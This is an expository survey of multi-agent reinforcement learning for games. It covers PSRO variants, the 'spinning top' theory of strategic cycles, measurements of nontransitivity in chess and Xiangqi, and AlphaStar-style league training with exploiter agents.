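With more than two players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, calculating even the restricted game's equilibrium can be infeasible. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a solver called α-Rank, which weights strategies by how common they would be if players kept switching to better replies. With a suitably changed best response, the method converges to a set of strategies that players would keep moving between, so a cycle can count as a solution.

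### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

A best response that beats the current meta-strategy may add little to the population. Global PSRO (Zhang and colleagues) therefore trains several candidates against different mixtures. It estimates the population exploitability after adding each candidate and keeps the one that lowers it most. It also keeps the opponent trained to make that estimate.

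The largest benchmark was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards simultaneously to win prizes. All methods had the same budget of game steps. The table gives their estimated population exploitability at two stages of training. NeuPL stores all its policies in one shared neural network.

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
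| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with equal weights and policy space diversity | 0.341 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with Nash and policy space diversity | 0.494 | 0.211 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |

Global PSRO did better with a quarter of the budget than PSRO with Nash did with the full budget. In a test on smaller games, most of this advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, so the selection step matters. In Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, PSRO with Nash did slightly better.

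Anytime PSRO was ahead of PSRO with Nash early on, but not by the end. The diversity bonus clearly helped with equal weights but not with Nash, which suggests that its value depends on the opponents a policy trains against.

The Goofspiel figures are averages of four runs and contain noticeable estimation error. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 at one point, although the true figure can't rise when a population only grows. Global PSRO's final lead of 0.086 over the next best method is about three times that rise.

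### Reducing the cost

Other recent work tries to reduce the number of games each round requires. PSRO normally trains each player's best response on its own set of games. In 2026 Bighashdel and colleagues instead played one set of games with the current meta-strategies and trained every player's response on the records. This worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, because a better response often leads to situations that the current policies rarely reach, and the records contained little data on them.

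The most effective remedy tested was to have players use the new, partly trained responses about half the time while games were being recorded. This came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with half as many training games. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy.

They also proved that if players deviate from the meta-strategy with probability δ during recording, and each response is within ε of the best, then no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by deviating from the final result, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At the most successful setting, δ = 0.5, this limit is ε + R. No player could ever gain more than R, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and only the experiments support the method.

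Filling in the payoff table can take more games than training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players with ten policies each. Adding the tenth policy for every player creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations. At 1,000 games each, that is about 3.4 million games, while training one best response may take only about 10,000.

The method fills a rough table with results from the training games themselves. It also limits how many policies it keeps, and a limit of 30 worked well in tests. To choose which policy to remove, it first groups the policies that form an equilibrium, then those that form an equilibrium among the rest, and so on. It removes the policy with the least weight in the last group.

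| Game | Speed compared with ordinary PSRO |
|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2.6 times as fast |
| Goofspiel, two players | 1.8 times as fast |
| Goofspiel, three players | 6.2 times as fast |

The method also had lower exploitability than the alternatives in both two-player games. However, Liu and colleagues combined it with policy space diversity in Leduc poker and with anytime PSRO's solver in Goofspiel, because neither combination helped in the other game. A new game would need similar tuning.

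Removing policies brings back the risk of forgetting, as with any limited archive, and PSRO is no longer certain to reach an equilibrium. The rough table also mixes results from early and late in each policy's training. Still, removing policies at random gave clearly worse results in Leduc poker, so even a rough table helps in deciding which ones to keep.

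## Measuring where cycles lie in real games

PSRO and similar methods escape a cycle by storing enough of the strategies in it, so the memory they need depends on how many strategies a game's cycles involve. That number may also differ between beginners and experts. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. In this model, there is little cycling among the worst and best strategies and a great deal among those in between.

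"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" bases its argument on what makes a game worth playing. Practice has to improve results, so stronger players must usually beat weaker ones. Players also need a choice of styles that counter each other, such as the different openings in chess. As players improve, results depend more on skill and less on style, so the shape narrows towards the top. It also narrows at the bottom, because very few strategies lose to all the others.

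If this is right, a strong learner has few cycles left to deal with, although weak attackers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

### Long cycles through secret signals

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go, StarCraft and many other games contain enormous cycles. The proof constructs strategies that recognise each other. It starts with any table of wins, draws and losses between a set of numbered strategies, which then play as follows:

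1. Each strategy uses its early moves to spell out its own number in binary code.
2. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. It looks up the result that the table prescribes for the two of them.
4. Both sides play to produce that result, so the prescribed loser loses on purpose.

This works as long as either player can still win when the signalling ends. If each player can send n bits before then, the game contains 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) whose results match the table, whatever the table is. The table could, for example, be a cycle in which every strategy beats all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first.

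| Game | Bits each player can send | Size of table guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5.58 | 47 by 47 |
| Go | At least 1,000 | At least 2^1000 by 2^1000 |
| Ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake | At least 36,000 | At least 2^36,000 by 2^36,000 |

The figure for Go comes from dividing the board into two halves of 180 points each, with the centre point left over. Each player fills one half, and the order in which they place their stones encodes a message. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. Black then either takes the centre point and plays to win, or resigns. The longest cycle in Go therefore has at least 2^1000 members, or about 10^301. In the video games, a player can send 60 bits a second, one with each tiny, harmless movement.

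These strategies are contrived. A program trained to win would not fill half the board in a coded order and then resign because its opponent had given the right code. The theorem works for any table of results, so it also guarantees 2^1000 Go strategies that form a perfect ranking, and it doesn't show that cycles are more common than orderly rankings. It gives only a lower limit on cycle length, since rock-paper-scissors has a cycle of three even though its players can't send any signals.

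The theorem also doesn't show how strong the players in these cycles are. To investigate this, Czarnecki and colleagues examined tic-tac-toe players that search a fixed number of moves ahead and choose the best move they find. A deeper search determines a player's moves sooner, which leaves fewer moves for signalling. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the search got deeper. This supports the claim that the top is narrow without relying on a sample of players, but only for one very small game and one kind of cycle.

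### Layers and Nash clusters

The simplest version of the spinning top is a layered game. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. From top to bottom, the layers grow until the widest one and then shrink. Any game fits this definition trivially if all its strategies are put in a single layer.

A single upset can spoil the layers. Suppose that an expert and a novice join the three throws of rock-paper-scissors. The expert beats everyone, and the novice loses to everyone except rock:

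| | Expert | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Rock** | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Novice** | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The novice has to share a layer with all three throws because it beats rock. If it lost to rock, it would have a layer of its own.

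Nash clustering tolerates such upsets. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole table, puts the strategies with positive probability in the first cluster, removes them and repeats the process with the rest. Here it gives three clusters:

- **Expert.** Nothing beats the expert, so the equilibrium is to play it every time.
- **Rock, paper and scissors.** Without the expert, the equilibrium is to play each throw a third of the time. The novice loses to this mixture by a third of a point on average, so it has no place in it.
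- **Novice.** Only the novice remains.

The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which form a very small spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues measure strength by a cluster's position and nontransitivity by its size. They proved that no cluster has a negative relative population performance against a later one. For example, rock loses to the novice, but the middle cluster can always use paper or scissors instead. When there are several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. This makes the clustering unique but can make the clusters larger than necessary.

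### Why a varied population helps

A learner that has to beat only rock may turn into the novice, which is a step down, but one that has to beat rock, paper and scissors must become the expert. Czarnecki and colleagues proved more generally that if a population contains a full Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher cluster.

A strategy that beats every member of a cluster can't come from that cluster or a lower one. It would also beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which on average at least draws with every strategy in that cluster and in every lower one.

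However, such a strategy may not exist. Suppose there is no expert, and there are three novices instead of one, each of which beats a different throw and loses to the other two. Rock, paper and scissors are still the top cluster, but none of them beats all three novices. A population of the three novices could not improve under this rule, although a rule requiring only a win on average would admit any of the throws.

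Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that covering one cluster also doesn't ensure that the population will cover the next. The guarantee is stronger in a layered game, where a population as large as the widest layer keeps improving until it reaches the top if every newcomer beats all the current members. A population that starts above the widest layer only needs to be as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Agents that begin by imitating good human players, or that search ahead, may therefore have fewer styles to cover. But measuring the layers of a large game requires exploring its whole game tree, so designers can't use these theorems to choose a population size.

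### Measurements of nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 by 3 board, Go and the wall-building game Quoridor on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, and StarCraft II. For StarCraft they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar. For the others they created 2,000 agents per game using three methods:

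- Some searched up to nine moves ahead for a win.
- Some searched in the same way for a loss, to fill in the bottom of the shape.
- Some chose moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 continuations.

Each setting had 50 versions that differed only in their random choices. Every pair of agents played twice, with each moving first once. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest agents. In 3 by 3 Go, even the best agents formed clusters of more than one, so a population needed some variety at that level too.

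To see how this affects learning, they ran a simple training process on each table of results. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. If several agents qualified, they added the weakest, to keep the process from jumping straight to a strong agent, which a real learner could rarely do.

The five-strategy example shows why population size matters. With a population of one, the novice replaces rock because it is the weakest strategy that beats rock. Paper or scissors then replaces the novice, and the process soon returns to rock. It never reaches the expert, because a weaker strategy always beats the current one. A population of two that starts with rock and the novice reaches the expert within three replacements, because by then no weaker strategy beats the two members on average.

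In the measured games, small populations also got stuck in cycles, and larger ones became stronger before they did. Above a critical size that varied by game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

### Games with a different shape

The same measurements gave different results for games that researchers designed for study. In the Elo game, where results follow Elo's formula exactly, a population of one is enough to avoid cycling. In the disc game, training cycled at every population size. Unless a population balances exactly around the centre, half of the strategies on the disc beat it on average, so there is nearly always a new one to add.

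In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top. Czarnecki and colleagues used a version with ten units and five battlefields, which has about 1,000 strategies. A player who divides the units into groups of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 can place them in 120 ways, and must vary the placement so that opponents can't predict it. Better play therefore requires more variety. Kuhn poker had a similar shape.

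They concluded that such games may pose problems that matter little for real ones. This seems too hasty for poker, because Kuhn poker is a small version of a game many people play for enjoyment. StarCraft is the only one of the nine real games with hidden information, which is the main reason good poker players vary their play.

### How much of the shape comes from the sample

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour, so a sample of 1,000 covers almost none of them. A cluster's size is the number of sampled agents in it, so if a sample contains more agents of middling strength, the middle clusters will tend to be larger even if the game has no special structure there.

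The sampling method probably thins out the best agents and those best at losing. An agent's random choices matter only when its search fails to reach the end of the game. In tic-tac-toe, a nine-move search always reaches the end, so all 50 versions of that agent play identically and count as one. Agents with shallow searches make many random moves, so most of their versions remain distinct. Part of this thinning reflects the game itself, since good play leaves fewer choices. But a perfect player often has several equally good moves, and a search that always picks the same one hides that variety.

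Czarnecki and colleagues also found the spinning-top shape in a purely random game. Each strategy's strength was drawn from a bell curve, and its result against an opponent was the difference in their strengths plus random noise specific to that pairing. If the noise is limited, a cluster can contain only strategies of similar strength. Most strategies have roughly average strength, so the largest clusters form near the average. When they instead spread Elo ratings evenly between 0 and 2,000 and added noise to the results, the clusters grew with strength and the spinning top did not appear. The two models also differ in other ways, but noise and a concentration of strategies near average strength are clearly enough to produce the shape.

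"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" presents the random game as a possible model of real ones. The random game also weakens the evidence from the nine real games, because finding a spinning top doesn't show that a game shares anything with the others beyond having many strategies of intermediate skill.

The StarCraft result has a separate problem, which Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaStar's agents never tried to lose, so the lower half of the spinning top should have been missing. It appeared because each new agent trained to beat the earlier ones, while the earliest agents never learned to defend against their successors. The earliest agents therefore lost to nearly every other agent, as agents designed to lose would. The measured shape describes AlphaStar's training run and may not describe StarCraft.

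### Othello, chess and Xiangqi

In *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) proposed measures for identifying cycling among coevolved players. They considered cycling a main cause of coevolution's mediocre results and designed an algorithm to reduce it, which they tested on Othello. Each player judged a position by adding up the weights it gave to the occupied squares. The algorithm found extremely strong players of this simple type, but this result doesn't show at what skill level cycles are most common.

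Sanjaya and colleagues studied cycles in human chess games. They argued that programs are a poor guide to human play, since a chess program with a limited search makes different mistakes from a weak person. They collected over a billion games from the websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and took 120,000 per month from Lichess.

Individual players rarely meet often enough to fill a payoff matrix, so the researchers sorted players into narrow bins by rating and treated each bin as one strategy. Each entry was the average result between two bins, with both colours weighted equally. If two bins had no games with a given choice of colours, the researchers used the result that Elo's formula predicts. They then calculated Nash clusters and counted the trios of bins that form a cycle.

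Both measures peaked between ratings of 1,300 and 1,700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 on both sites. The clusters were never much larger than 50, and when Czarnecki and colleagues' training process used populations of 50 or more, it converged on these tables.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found a peak at middle ratings.

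These results extend the evidence to human play, but the method has serious weaknesses:

- A rating bin averages over many people. If attackers beat defensive players of the same rating, the average hides it.
- Elo's formula contains no cycles, so every entry it fills in makes the table more orderly. This probably happens most at the extremes, where few people play, which would help to produce a spinning top.
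- Chance can create cycles between neighbouring bins. For players 10 points apart, the expected score is only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 1,000 games, the average could easily be off by that much.

Chance is a bigger problem in the Xiangqi data. Even 50 bins would make 1,225 pairs, which leaves about eight games per pair.

The ratings may also be unreliable. Websites usually match players with similar ratings, and the analysis by Hamilton and colleagues helps explain why ratings may never settle with this kind of matching when cycles exist.

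Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles could explain why many chess players get stuck at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700, since players there must learn to answer many different styles. Their evidence is that cycles are most common at the ratings where there are the most players. But this would also happen if cycles were easier to find where there are more players. Both sites also give newcomers a fixed starting rating, which affects where players gather.

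### Telling cycles from chance

Any count of cycles needs a comparison with what chance would produce. If coin tosses decided every match, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic. Repeated best response would nearly always go in circles too. It can stop only at a pair of pure strategies that are best responses to each other. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) gives the expected number of such pairs in a zero-sum game with random payoffs and n strategies per player, a result due to Goldman:

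2n / C(2n, n)

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The expected number is 0.3 with three strategies each and about 1/9,000 with ten. So noisy measurements can make an orderly game look cyclic, and a real game can contain many cycles and still be far more orderly than a random one.

Li and colleagues reported a cycle between three versions of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program saved during self-play. The first beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with probability 0.54, and the third beat the first with probability 0.63. Their text names a different winner in the last match, but only this reading gives a cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games. In 100 games without draws, a player would score 54 or more against an equal opponent about a quarter of the time, so the 0.54 result is weak evidence unless that pair played many more games.

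The paper's own program, JiangJun, combined search with PSRO. A newly trained attacker won 8.41% of its games against JiangJun, compared with 25.53% against the AlphaZero-style program. This fits the idea that training against a mixture of opponents removes weaknesses. But JiangJun also won over 85% of its games against the AlphaZero-style program, so the difference may partly reflect its greater general strength.

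Bertrand and colleagues tested how the apparent cycles change as the data improve. Their method splits a table of results into several disc games, at most one of which is transitive, and classifies the whole table by the largest. In the transitive case every player has a strength s and a consistency v, and the log-odds that player i beats player j are

vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The more consistent a player is, the more reliably it beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. On Czarnecki and colleagues' tables, this method classified Go and AlphaStar as mainly transitive, and Blotto and Kuhn poker as mainly cyclic.

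They then applied it to 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players. Chess appeared fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. In 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, the results were less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. This suggests that some apparent cycles in chess come from having too few games per pair, and that StarCraft probably has more real ones. The chess result also matches what the spinning top predicts for strong players. However, the data contain no weak or average players, so they can't show whether cycles are more common among average players. A table that is mainly transitive can also contain smaller cycles.

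*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies these ideas to language models. It splits preferences into strength and cycles by averaging results over a uniform population, which has the same drawback as row averages.

Large comparisons of language models still tend to assume a single scale. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes a system run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle that ranks models across ten games, including chess and poker, and gives each model one overall strength using the same formula as Elo. To save money, the system stops scheduling matches between two models in a particular game once the fitted ratings make their order look clear, which reduced the number of matches by 61.7%. This is efficient if the games are transitive. But if a lower-rated model regularly beats a higher-rated one, the system may soon stop scheduling that pair, so it collects the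 least data on the upsets that would reveal a cycle.

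## AlphaStar's league of main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained most against the past opponents that beat it most often. Its training pool, called the league, also contained exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in other agents rather than to play well in general.

In StarCraft II each player commands one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Players gather resources and build an army, and a player loses when all their buildings are gone. They see only what is near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what their opponent is building. A game lasts about ten minutes, and an agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step.

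In AlphaStar's first league, which DeepMind described in January 2019, each agent had its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or using more of a certain unit, but there were no permanent exploiters. Agents from this league beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind drew the agents from the league's Nash mixture without replacement, so neither player met the same one twice. MaNa then beat a newer prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do.

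The final version of AlphaStar gave its agents fixed roles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 frozen copies along the way. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps someone practise by trying to expose that person's flaws, and who doesn't need to beat anyone else.

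### Who plays whom

All 12 agents started from networks that imitated human games. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and all past players | Current main agents | All past players |
| **Saves a copy to the league** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
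| **Resets to the imitation network** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

At the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours.

A main agent divides its games as follows:

- 35% are self-play against the current main agents.
- 50% are against past players of every kind, chosen by win rate.
- 15% are against past main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If none of these gives it trouble, it uses the games for self-play.

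A main exploiter restarts from the imitation network, which the main agents soon far surpass. If the exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games against them, it spends half its time playing their older copies, which it beats often enough to learn from.

League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies may be easy to counter because no main exploiter attacks the league exploiters, but this is acceptable since only the main agents have to be robust. Resetting an exploiter helps keep the attacks varied because it may find a different one each time.

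### Choosing opponents by win rate

Under fictitious play's equal weights, an agent with hundreds of past opponents wastes many games on players it nearly always beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents by results instead. Agent A meets saved player B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where x_B is the probability that A beats B, and the sum covers every player C that A could meet. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of f:

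- **(1 − x)^p** favours the hardest opponents, and does so more strongly when p is larger. This is the default.
- **x(1 − x)** favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling.

Suppose A beats three players with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its games would be divided like this:

| Weighting | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% of the time | Beaten 10% of the time |
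|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source version of the league, uses p = 2 against past exploiters.

The first weighting matters most for exploits, which are strong but rare. Suppose an agent beats 899 of 900 saved players 99% of the time, but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. With equal weights, it would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely lower the agent's average win rate. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in about 90% of its games, so training pushes it to improve its worst result rather than its average. The same difference determined whether Hevia Fajardo and Lehre's simple algorithm found the equilibrium quickly.

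### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified setup, using one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Training lasted 10^10 steps, about a twentieth of the steps each main agent trained for in the full run.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
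| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

A relative population performance of 50% means that two leagues are evenly matched. Each type of exploiter improved both measures.

However, parts of the test favour the larger leagues. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters had already played against similar opponents. Exploiters also count as members of their own league, so adding them can raise the league's relative population performance even if the main agents haven't improved. The larger leagues may also have used more computation, because each exploiter is another agent to train.

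A second test compared ways of choosing opponents in a league that contained only main agents. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues took the main agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
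| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play reached almost the same Elo as the combined method, but at a typical point in training, the self-play agent lost to one of its own past versions more often than it won. This is a much milder cycle than the one in rock-paper-scissors. Training only against past players prevented most of this forgetting but produced much weaker agents. The combined method learned about as fast as self-play and forgot no more than either of the other methods.

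### What human games added

AlphaStar also relied heavily on human play. Its networks first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalized agents for departing from the imitation network's choices. Main agents also received rewards for matching the build order (the sequence of a player's first buildings and units) and other features of a human game.

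The same simplified setting shows how much each part contributed:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty added | 1,400 |
| With the rewards added | 1,540 |
| With both kinds of exploiter added | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, rated 418. Human data raised the agent's rating by 1,391 points, and exploiters added another 284. The paper's rating formula uses e instead of the usual Elo base of 10, so a 284-point lead means winning about 67% of games rather than 84%.

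Starting from human play was not enough by itself, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to imitation. The penalty added far more. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more, so it goes back to ground units before it can learn to use aircraft well. Human data keeps the agent trying such strategies long enough to improve them.

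Exploiters look for strategies that the main agents can't handle. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of the human data, because the tests added exploiters only after all the human data was in place. Exploiters also depend on human data, since they restart from the imitation network. The 284-point gain therefore shows what exploiters add to agents already trained on human data, and they could add much less without that data.

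### Evidence against cycling

Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash mixture of all the players saved up to each point in the full run. Recent players received most of the weight, whereas old players would have kept returning to the mixture if training had cycled through the same strategies. One main agent, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it.

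They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%. About 3,000,000 involved an exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. There were far more possible trios with an exploiter, but this explains only part of the difference. If a quarter of the 900 players were main agents, about 1 in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 1 in 10,000 trios of main agents alone.

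Both of these results compare league players only with each other, so they can't reveal a weakness that no player in the league had found. A better test used 17 opponents from outside the league, each trained to follow a human strategy chosen by the researchers. The main agents could beat a steadily growing share of these opponents as training went on.

The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But the decline could also be due to disengagement. After each reset, a main exploiter has about 22 hours to catch up with agents that may have been training for weeks. If it can't, it will fail even when the main agents still have weaknesses.

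### Matches against people

The final agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, against people who had opted in to the experiment.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation networks alone had averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

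People had little chance to study AlphaStar under these conditions. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches measured its strength but did not directly test how easily people could exploit it in repeated play. They cut short an earlier round of games because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity.

*TStarBots* (2018) reports that one of its StarCraft agents, an earlier and simpler program than AlphaStar, lost consistently once a human opponent had played it repeatedly and worked out that it preferred to attack early with Zerglings, which are small units that take few resources to build.

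AlphaStar's published games also contain weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets near the enemy base at the start of the game. They attribute this to poor scouting. The 17 hand-picked strategies had included a cannon rush, so steady progress on that test did not guarantee a good defence against human players. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) gives further examples, including a game in which AlphaStar built many flying Corruptors that were ineffective against its opponent's ground army. These selected cases don't show how often such mistakes occurred.

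### Copies with less computing power

A league needs enough computing power for its exploiters to catch up after each reset. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found this in *TStarBot-X* when they copied AlphaStar's league for matches between Zerg players. Their copy had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

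Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder as the main agent improved. The imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so exploiters had to improve more after each reset.

Han and colleagues therefore changed how exploiters start:

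- Some began from one of six networks that had specialised in a particular unit or strategy from human games.
- Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent. They started from scratch only if there was no such exploiter.

In week-long tests, the new league used a much wider range of units. Its main agents clearly improved in relative population performance, but the league as a whole improved only slightly. A further change, which kept each agent close to its own recent version during the first four minutes of a game, again raised performance significantly. After 57 days of training, a system with all of these changes and some hand-written rules won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players.

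The first group of exploiters started from networks trained on human games, so the benefits of exploiters and human data are again hard to separate. Even AlphaStar's Zerg agent showed little variety in its published games against other Zerg players, where Han and colleagues found that it built only four kinds of fighting unit.

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) had more success with a Terran league that used at most about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. The league had several main agents, and new agents could branch off from existing ones. The program won every match against invited players, including 2–0 wins over two professionals. These matches were short, and Huang and colleagues note that the program had no limit on how fast it could act. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) also keeps AlphaStar's three roles and aims to train exploiters with less data.

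### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues made their own copy of AlphaStar's league in 2023 and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that searching freely for a weakness becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. Their league, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters a goal, which is to follow one of 193 strategies taken from human games. After each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

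- **Explorative (50%).** It starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. This can uncover a whole plan that the main agent has neglected.
- **Exploitative (30%).** It starts from the current main agent and perfects one of that agent's most successful strategies. This can uncover weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
- **Unconditioned (20%).** It searches freely, as in AlphaStar.

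ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict the opponent's strategy and earn rewards for scouting that improves the prediction. Huang and colleagues tested the changes separately in five-day runs. They measured each main agent's lowest win rate against any main agent saved in these runs.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random strategies | 12% |
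| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With goal-conditioned exploiters | 21% |
| With goal-conditioned exploiters, prediction and scouting | 50% |

Giving exploiters random human strategies helped, and choosing the strategies well helped more. The combination did much better than either change alone. This makes sense because an agent has to recognise an attack before it can use the right defence.

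After ten days, the main agents played every player in both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any player was 44%, and the AlphaStar copy's was 1%. Their average win rates were closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%. The copy was trained for about a twentieth as many steps as the original AlphaStar, so its 1% is not an estimate of the original's lowest win rate.

Huang and colleagues then had three professionals each play 20 games against the same ROA-Star agent, with breaks to watch replays and a week between the first ten games and the last ten. AlphaStar had not been tested this way. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 of its 20 games against the three players.

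Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, since nobody found a strategy that beat the agent every time. But its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. It won an opening best-of-five match against each of them, which means it won at least three of the first five games. It therefore won at most 7 of the last 15 against the two players who finished level with it. A best-of-five match alone would have overstated its strength against opponents who had time to study it.

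### Leagues without human data

A few smaller experiments have trained leagues without human games. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II. The population-based methods started with an agent trained against the game's built-in opponent. Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agents and trained a new attacker against each one. The results below are for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen.

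| Method | Best Elo (left / right) | New attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | Not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League with exploiters | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league produced some of the strongest agents, but it trained for more than twice as many steps as the other methods. Its agents were still almost as easy to exploit as the starting agent. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. A league can therefore greatly improve an agent's rating without making it hard to exploit.

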